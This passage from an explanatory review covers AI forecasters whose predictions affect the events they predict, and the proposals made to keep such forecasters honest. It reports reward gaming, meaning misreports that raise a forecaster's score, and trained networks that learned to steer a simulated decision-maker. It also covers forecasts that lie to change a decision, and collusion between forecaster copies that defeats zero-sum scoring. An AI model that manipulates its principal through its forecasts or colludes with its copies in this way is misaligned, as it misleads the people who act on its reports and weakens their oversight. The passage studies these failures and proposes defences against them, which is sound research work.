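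Even when the forecast has less influence, so that only one fixed point exists, a proper score can reward a different report more. The proof starts from a world in which every report comes true. Because G bends upwards, some report there scores better than the chosen fixed point. If the event's probability then moves very slightly from each report towards that fixed point, no other report is quite accurate, but scores change so little that the same report still scores better than the fixed point.

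Chan reached a similar result for two outcomes in 2022 and tested whether audits would help. In Chan's model, the forecaster expects a fine that grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. Larger fines bring the forecaster's best report closer to honesty, but no finite fine makes it fully honest unless the probability is 0, one half or 1. Like the score, the fine barely penalizes a small enough lie. Paying the forecaster a flat fee, so that the fine is the only incentive, would work, but the auditor would need a way to detect the error, and Chan doesn't know how one would fine an AI system.

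The formula limits the gap between the best report and the true probability to half the steepest slope of f under the Brier score, and to about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic score. If changing the report changes the event's probability by at most a quarter as much, the gap can be up to 12.5 percentage points under the Brier score and 5.6 under the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, the analyst's best report would be about 87%, for a true probability of 82%. The Brier score does much worse when the forecast has more influence, because if f is a straight line with a slope above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1.

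With two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule with G′(q) = e^(Kq). G′/G″ is then 1/K at every report, so a large K keeps the error small everywhere. But it also makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope of f is at most 0.25, K must be 25, and a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 270,000 times as much when the probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. They expect that a model trained this way could become much worse at forecasting where the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

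Even under this rule, the forecaster would prefer some fixed points to others. In the bank example, the forecaster would prefer the 90% chance of a run under this rule and the 10% chance under its mirror image.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. This is because reports can vary in more than one direction. An exponential rule heavily penalizes errors in the direction in which G increases, but the forecaster can also err along a level line, where G is constant. Penalizing those errors just as heavily would require every level line to be a tiny loop, which is impossible because the lines are nested inside one another and the outer ones can't all be tiny.

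To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five outcomes and a forecaster paid by the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear functions f and found the optimal report for all but 52, for which the computation took too long. On average, the report was 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point, with medians of 0.076 and 0.092. Shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1. The lopsidedness of the fixed point predicted the error better than the forecaster's degree of influence did.

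These are toy models in which the forecaster strongly influences the outcome. The lines that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results imply that this influence, measured as the largest factor by which f multiplies a change in the report, averaged about 0.56. The simulations show that substantial errors are common under strong influence, but not how much influence a real forecaster has.

### Would a trained model learn to use its influence?

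The theorems describe a forecaster that seeks the report with the best expected score. A language model has this aim only if its training produces it, and most current training gives it no reason to try to influence outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B to forecast real events from information that left out the outcome, with proper scores as the reward. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. Both this study and the one by Ye and colleagues trained on events that had already resolved, which no forecast could change. In such training f is flat, so the honest report has the best expected score.

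Training on live questions weakens this defence, because the events are still open when the model makes its forecast. Han and colleagues trained small models on such questions, though they report no sign that the forecasts affected the events. If forecasts did affect events, the result would depend on the training algorithm. An ordinary gradient step, the small adjustment by which most neural networks learn, treats the outcome as fixed and moves the report towards whatever would have scored better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if this process settles, it does so at a fixed point. A policy-gradient method instead makes a report more likely if a high score followed it, whether the score came from accuracy or from influence on the event.

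GRPO, the policy-gradient method used in several of the forecasting projects, subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score. This should give some protection against rewarding a forecast for making the event more predictable, because such a forecast improves the other forecasts' scores too.

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if no developer deliberately trains it to. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

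**Selection among models.** Developers may train many versions of a model and keep those that score best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection with a program that had to predict two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for the second number removed the randomness from the next value of the first, so a deliberate error on the second number made the first easier to predict next time.

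Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often made the deliberate error. In a simulated news service, the same method predicted users' clicks more accurately, but it also changed their interests faster and further. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy showed this extra shift, which suggests that a weak model may pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The experiments used very small programs, but they show that selection can reward influence where gradient descent does not. Hudson adds that economic competition could do the same, for example if customers kept buying from the forecaster with the best record.

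**Training without gradients.** Powerful models might one day be trained by something other than gradient descent. The nearest evidence is again from Krueger and colleagues, who tested Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In their game, one move gave a higher immediate reward but lowered the next round's reward. They set the program to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have chosen that move, but in three of five runs it chose the other, cooperative move 80 to 90% of the time. After cooperating once it usually cooperated again, so most of its cooperative moves came in rounds whose reward had not been lowered, which made cooperation look like the more rewarding move. A result from a two-move game is weak evidence about whatever might replace gradient descent in a large model.

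**Search inside the model.** A model might compare possible reports by their expected scores, either because developers built it to or because it learned to. It would then be the kind of forecaster the theorems describe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers whether training could produce an "inner optimizer", a process within the model that pursues goals the training never rewarded, and whether a model might pass through a dangerous stage before becoming an honest predictor. This case is theoretical.

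A model trained only on past events might behave differently once it knows that people will act on its forecasts. If it has learned to seek a good score, it may use its influence to get one. But it may have learned only to report what it expects to happen. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a model could settle only on a fixed point, because any other report would differ from what the model expects to happen once it makes that report. Training on past events rewards both habits equally, so we can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

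In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated principal used the forecasts to choose among them. Hudson deliberately let the training reward the networks for their effect on that choice. They learned to steer the principal towards actions with predictable results, and their forecasts became less accurate across all the actions. When Hudson removed the reward for influence, which made the training resemble training on past events, the manipulation declined but did not disappear. Training the networks on historical data beforehand made no major difference, so it did not prevent manipulation once later training rewarded influence.

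## How can forecasts that influence events be kept honest?

Under a proper score, a forecaster that can influence an event can gain by making it easier to predict. Some proposals exclude that gain from training so that the forecaster never learns to pursue it. Others change the question or the score so that making the event easier to predict brings no gain.

### Retraining until the forecast is stable

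A developer can announce a forecast, record how often the event then happens, and retrain the forecaster on the results as though the forecast had not affected them. Under a strictly proper score, the best new report is the frequency just observed. If f(q) is the probability of the event after a forecast of q, each report q is therefore followed by a report of f(q). Suppose an analyst's forecast of a young company's survival affects its funding, and f(q) = 0.8 + 0.25(q − 0.8). A first report of 40% makes the probability of survival 70%. Reporting 70% makes it 77.5%, and reporting 77.5% makes it 79.4%. The reports approach 80%, the only fixed point, which is called stable because retraining no longer changes it.

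Treutlein and Hudson note that this process always settles if the slope of f is everywhere smaller than 1 in size. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters, which has three conditions. The loss (the penalty that training minimises) must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, its slope must change at a rate of at most β, and the data's sensitivity to the model must be below γ/β. For the Brier score of a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is again 1. Neural networks generally fail the first condition, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three fails.

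Hudson describes a hospital where retraining would never reach a stable forecast. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% brings the care, so 20% of these patients die. Retraining lowers the forecast to 20%, the care stops, and 90% die. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems. It can't find a stable forecast here, though, because none exists.

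When there are several stable reports, the one the forecaster reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, a first forecast of 59% eventually leads to 10%, and one of 61% leads to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than a forecaster that picks the fixed point with its best score. They also warn that developers could accidentally undo this safeguard by choosing training settings based on total score, because this favors influence, just as selecting among models does.

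### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an AI forecaster only on answers that nobody reads. A random mechanism occasionally withholds an answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting how likely the event is if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the forecaster has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read an answer.

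This suits warnings particularly well, because someone who asks about future risks wants to know what would happen if nobody acted, and hopes the warning will lead people to prevent it.

But the method only works for questions whose outcomes people can observe without having read the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second forecaster the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict what happens when they read the second one's answer. Each score also requires erasing an answer people could have used. If the mechanism erases 1% of answers, a hundred questions yield about one score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside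 the system's model of the world. This saves the real answers, but makes the forecast depend on how well the model represents a situation that never occurs.

### Training that ignores consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to all of training. They call training consequence-invariant if the real or predicted effects of using a model's forecasts never influence its score, its updates or which version the developers keep. The model learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may later add the observed effects of its forecasts to the data for a new model, but may not use them to choose between models. This rules out the most natural way to pick a forecaster, keeping the one whose forecasts came true.

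The design allows the model to predict the effects of its own forecasts, and relies on those predictions. A separate program queries the model for the event's probability if the announced forecast were q, and searches for a fixed point, a q that equals the resulting probability. If it finds several, it chooses among them by criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, that criterion would favor the 10% forecast. If there is no fixed point, the program can announce the forecast that comes closest to being one.

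Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous model is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous models among those with a similar loss before training, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not directly reward those errors. But they don't measure either number, and they specify requirements for the system without building it. They acknowledge that developers would find it hard to verify from a model's outputs that its training met the formal requirement.

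Even a model that meets the requirement could steer events in some cases. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast itself sets the chance of an upward move, within limits. Every forecast within those limits is accurate, so accuracy alone does not stop the model from steering. The requirement makes the model treat mirror-image outcomes alike, so it cannot always steer towards +5 rather than −5, for example. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

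### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking how likely an event is on the assumption that the asker never learns the answer. People who ask for a forecast intend to read it, so that assumption is false by the time they have it. If their beliefs affect the event, they have learned the probability for a situation they are not in. Heitzig therefore wants the forecast to account for its own effect. When there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would each be correct once read, Heitzig wants nobody to have to choose among them, because a capable system could learn to exploit that choice.

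His solution is for the forecaster to report a set of probabilities. A reader might act on any part of the set, so it must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing any part of it or from announcing nothing. Several sets may meet this requirement, but the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The forecaster reports that smallest set.

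In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Without a forecast, the chance would be 40%. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once announced, but announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it further, and so on down to 10%. Suppose the forecaster must report a range, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single value within it. The answer is then 10% to 40%, the range between the chance without a forecast and the accurate forecast that repeated updating would reach.

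That answer leaves out two forecasts that would also come true. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every fixed point, but it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. Someone still has to choose between the rules, though they can do so before knowing the question. Training is also difficult, because proper scores don't easily extend to sets. Heitzig would train a network to predict a single probability for each possible announcement, and score that prediction. But we only observe an outcome for the announcement actually made, and he leaves open how the network should learn about the others.

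### Asking for one forecast per action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the principal might take. If the forecast affects the event only through the principal's choice of action, the probability given each action does not depend on the forecast. In the outbreak example, any one probability would be wrong, but the forecaster can correctly say that the chance is 100% without the social distancing order and 0% with it.

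The list of actions has to be detailed enough to capture the forecast's influence. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence the meal, since predicting that the diner won't enjoy it might lead them to order something cheap. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast may not exist unless the action accounts for all of the forecast's influence.

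Even when a forecast can remain accurate after people act on it, a proper score may not reward the forecaster for giving it. Othman and Sandholm (2010) give an example in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A, and the expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster understates A's chance as 0.2 and reports B honestly, the decision-maker takes B, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The lie halves the decision-maker's chance of success, and it can't be checked against an outcome because A is never tried.

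The hospital faces the same problem. An honest forecaster would report a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The hospital would then provide the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports a risk above 90% with care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.09.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can keep a single forecaster honest when the principal always takes the action that looks best. The principal can avoid this result by dropping one of these conditions.

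One option, proposed by Chen and colleagues (2011), is to choose actions partly at random, giving each some chance, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Rare actions then count as much in expectation as common ones, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is likely to be chosen. In the example, the lie about A would worsen the expected total by (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. But the principal must sometimes take actions that look terrible. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and notes that making such actions very rare would require enormous amounts of training data.

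Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the principal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed that honesty then maximizes the expected reward, but so does any false forecast that leads to the same action. Boeken and colleagues make honesty about the chosen action strictly best by adding a proper score for that action's forecast, small enough that the forecaster never gains by steering the principal to a worse action. The forecaster still loses no reward by giving false forecasts about the other actions if the choice stays the same. Suppose success is worth 1, and the added score is 0.2 times one minus the Brier score. Honesty then earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 in the example, and the lie earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. The principal has to express their goals as numbers and know the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Hudson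 adds that the method can fail if outcomes change what the principal wants or how they report it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Using several forecasters weakens the incentive to mislead. Treutlein and Hudson consider a simple prediction market that announces a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. A trader with a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the influence, so the limit on its misreporting is also a tenth as large. Under the Brier score, when f has a slope of 0.25, that limit falls from 12.5 percentage points to 1.25.

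Hudson's proposal removes the incentive to steer the principal toward actions that make the event easier to predict by making the forecasters' rewards zero-sum. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. If the principal's choice makes the event easier to predict, everyone's score improves and the difference stays the same.

Suppose a second, honest forecaster reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Hudson's principal judges each action by the most favorable forecast for it, so understating A as 0.2 no longer changes the choice. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest rival's 0.25. Even if the principal had switched to B, both forecasters would have scored 0.1875, giving the liar no advantage over the rival. Exaggerating B as 0.6 would change the choice, but the liar's expected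 score would then be (0.6 − 0.25)² = 0.1225 worse than the rival's.

Hudson proves that if at least two forecasters compete in this way and all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly about that action. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve both results for every possible set of preferences. The principal can search a long list of actions by repeatedly asking which half to keep, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

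Forecasts for the other actions can still be false. In the example, a forecaster could report 0.1 for B without penalty, as long as the principal takes A. Hudson describes a principal who corrects this by taking any action the forecasters disagree about, but then even a tiny error in a report could lead to a bad choice.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the experiment where small networks had learned to steer a simulated principal. Each action had eight possible outcomes, eight variables described the situation, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The manipulative networks were the most accurate about whichever action the principal took, so they would have appeared to have the best track record. Networks trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate across all eight actions, and their principals' results kept improving after the results of principals with manipulative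 advisers had levelled off.

Hudson also used zero-sum scoring to retrain networks that had already become manipulative. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, while competing against a slightly different version reduced manipulation faster and further. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way the principal combined their reports, but all the tests were in this small artificial world.

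Collusion is a more serious problem than the theorem suggests. If both forecasters understate A as 0.2, the principal takes B and both earn zero, just as they would if both were honest. Either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A, which is why the theorem excludes this outcome. But two forecasters that share some other goal may not care about that gain, and lying together scores no worse than honesty. Two copies of one model might also recognise that they will always give the same answer, in which case every answer earns zero. An earlier version of Hudson's paper finds that groups that coordinate can help, because the others can join forces to profit from one forecaster's lie, but this result still assumes that they all want higher scores.

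The assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities also matters. Suppose the first forecaster knows them, but its rival believes that A has a 0.4 chance and B a 0.45 chance. If the first is honest, the principal takes A, and the first beats its rival by (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If it understates A as 0.3, the principal takes B, where the rival's error is larger, and the first wins by (0.45 − 0.25)² = 0.04, so the better-informed forecaster again gains by lying. Hudson recognises that the theory needs to cover unequal information, and notes that the slightly different versions in the experiment did not become dishonest. However, those versions came from the same network, so the experiment provides little evidence about competitors with very different knowledge.

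### Subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the part of the expected Brier score that comes from the event's unpredictability, f(q)(1 − f(q)), and subtracting it. This leaves only the penalty for inaccuracy, (q − f(q))², which is zero for an accurate report and positive for any other. The analyst who did best by reporting 95% would now do best by reporting 80%.

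The principal doesn't know f, so it has to estimate the unpredictability from outcomes. If it observes n outcomes after the same report, and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty is

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The formula needs at least two outcomes, because with only one it would divide by zero. With two, it simplifies to the product of the two errors. For a forecast q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens both times, q² if it happens neither time, and −q(1 − q) if it happens once. Squaring the error of a single outcome always counts the outcome's randomness as error. When two outcomes are independent, their random parts cancel on average, so the expected penalty is exactly (q − f(q))², where f(q) is the probability of the event when the forecast is q.

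The adjusted score removes the reward for predictability but doesn't favor good outcomes. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero. With conditional forecasts, the principal needs at least two outcomes for each action it takes, and learns nothing about the actions it doesn't take. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster no longer gains by understating A, but it doesn't lose either. To make honesty about every action strictly better for the forecaster, the principal would again have to take each action sometimes.

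The method's main limitation is that it needs many independent outcomes for the same forecast. A hospital can observe many similar patients, and a bank can observe many similar borrowers. But if a recession causes many borrowers to default together, the forecast errors no longer cancel out, and the forecaster can again gain by making the outcomes more predictable. An election happens only once after its forecast, so the principal can't calculate the penalty.
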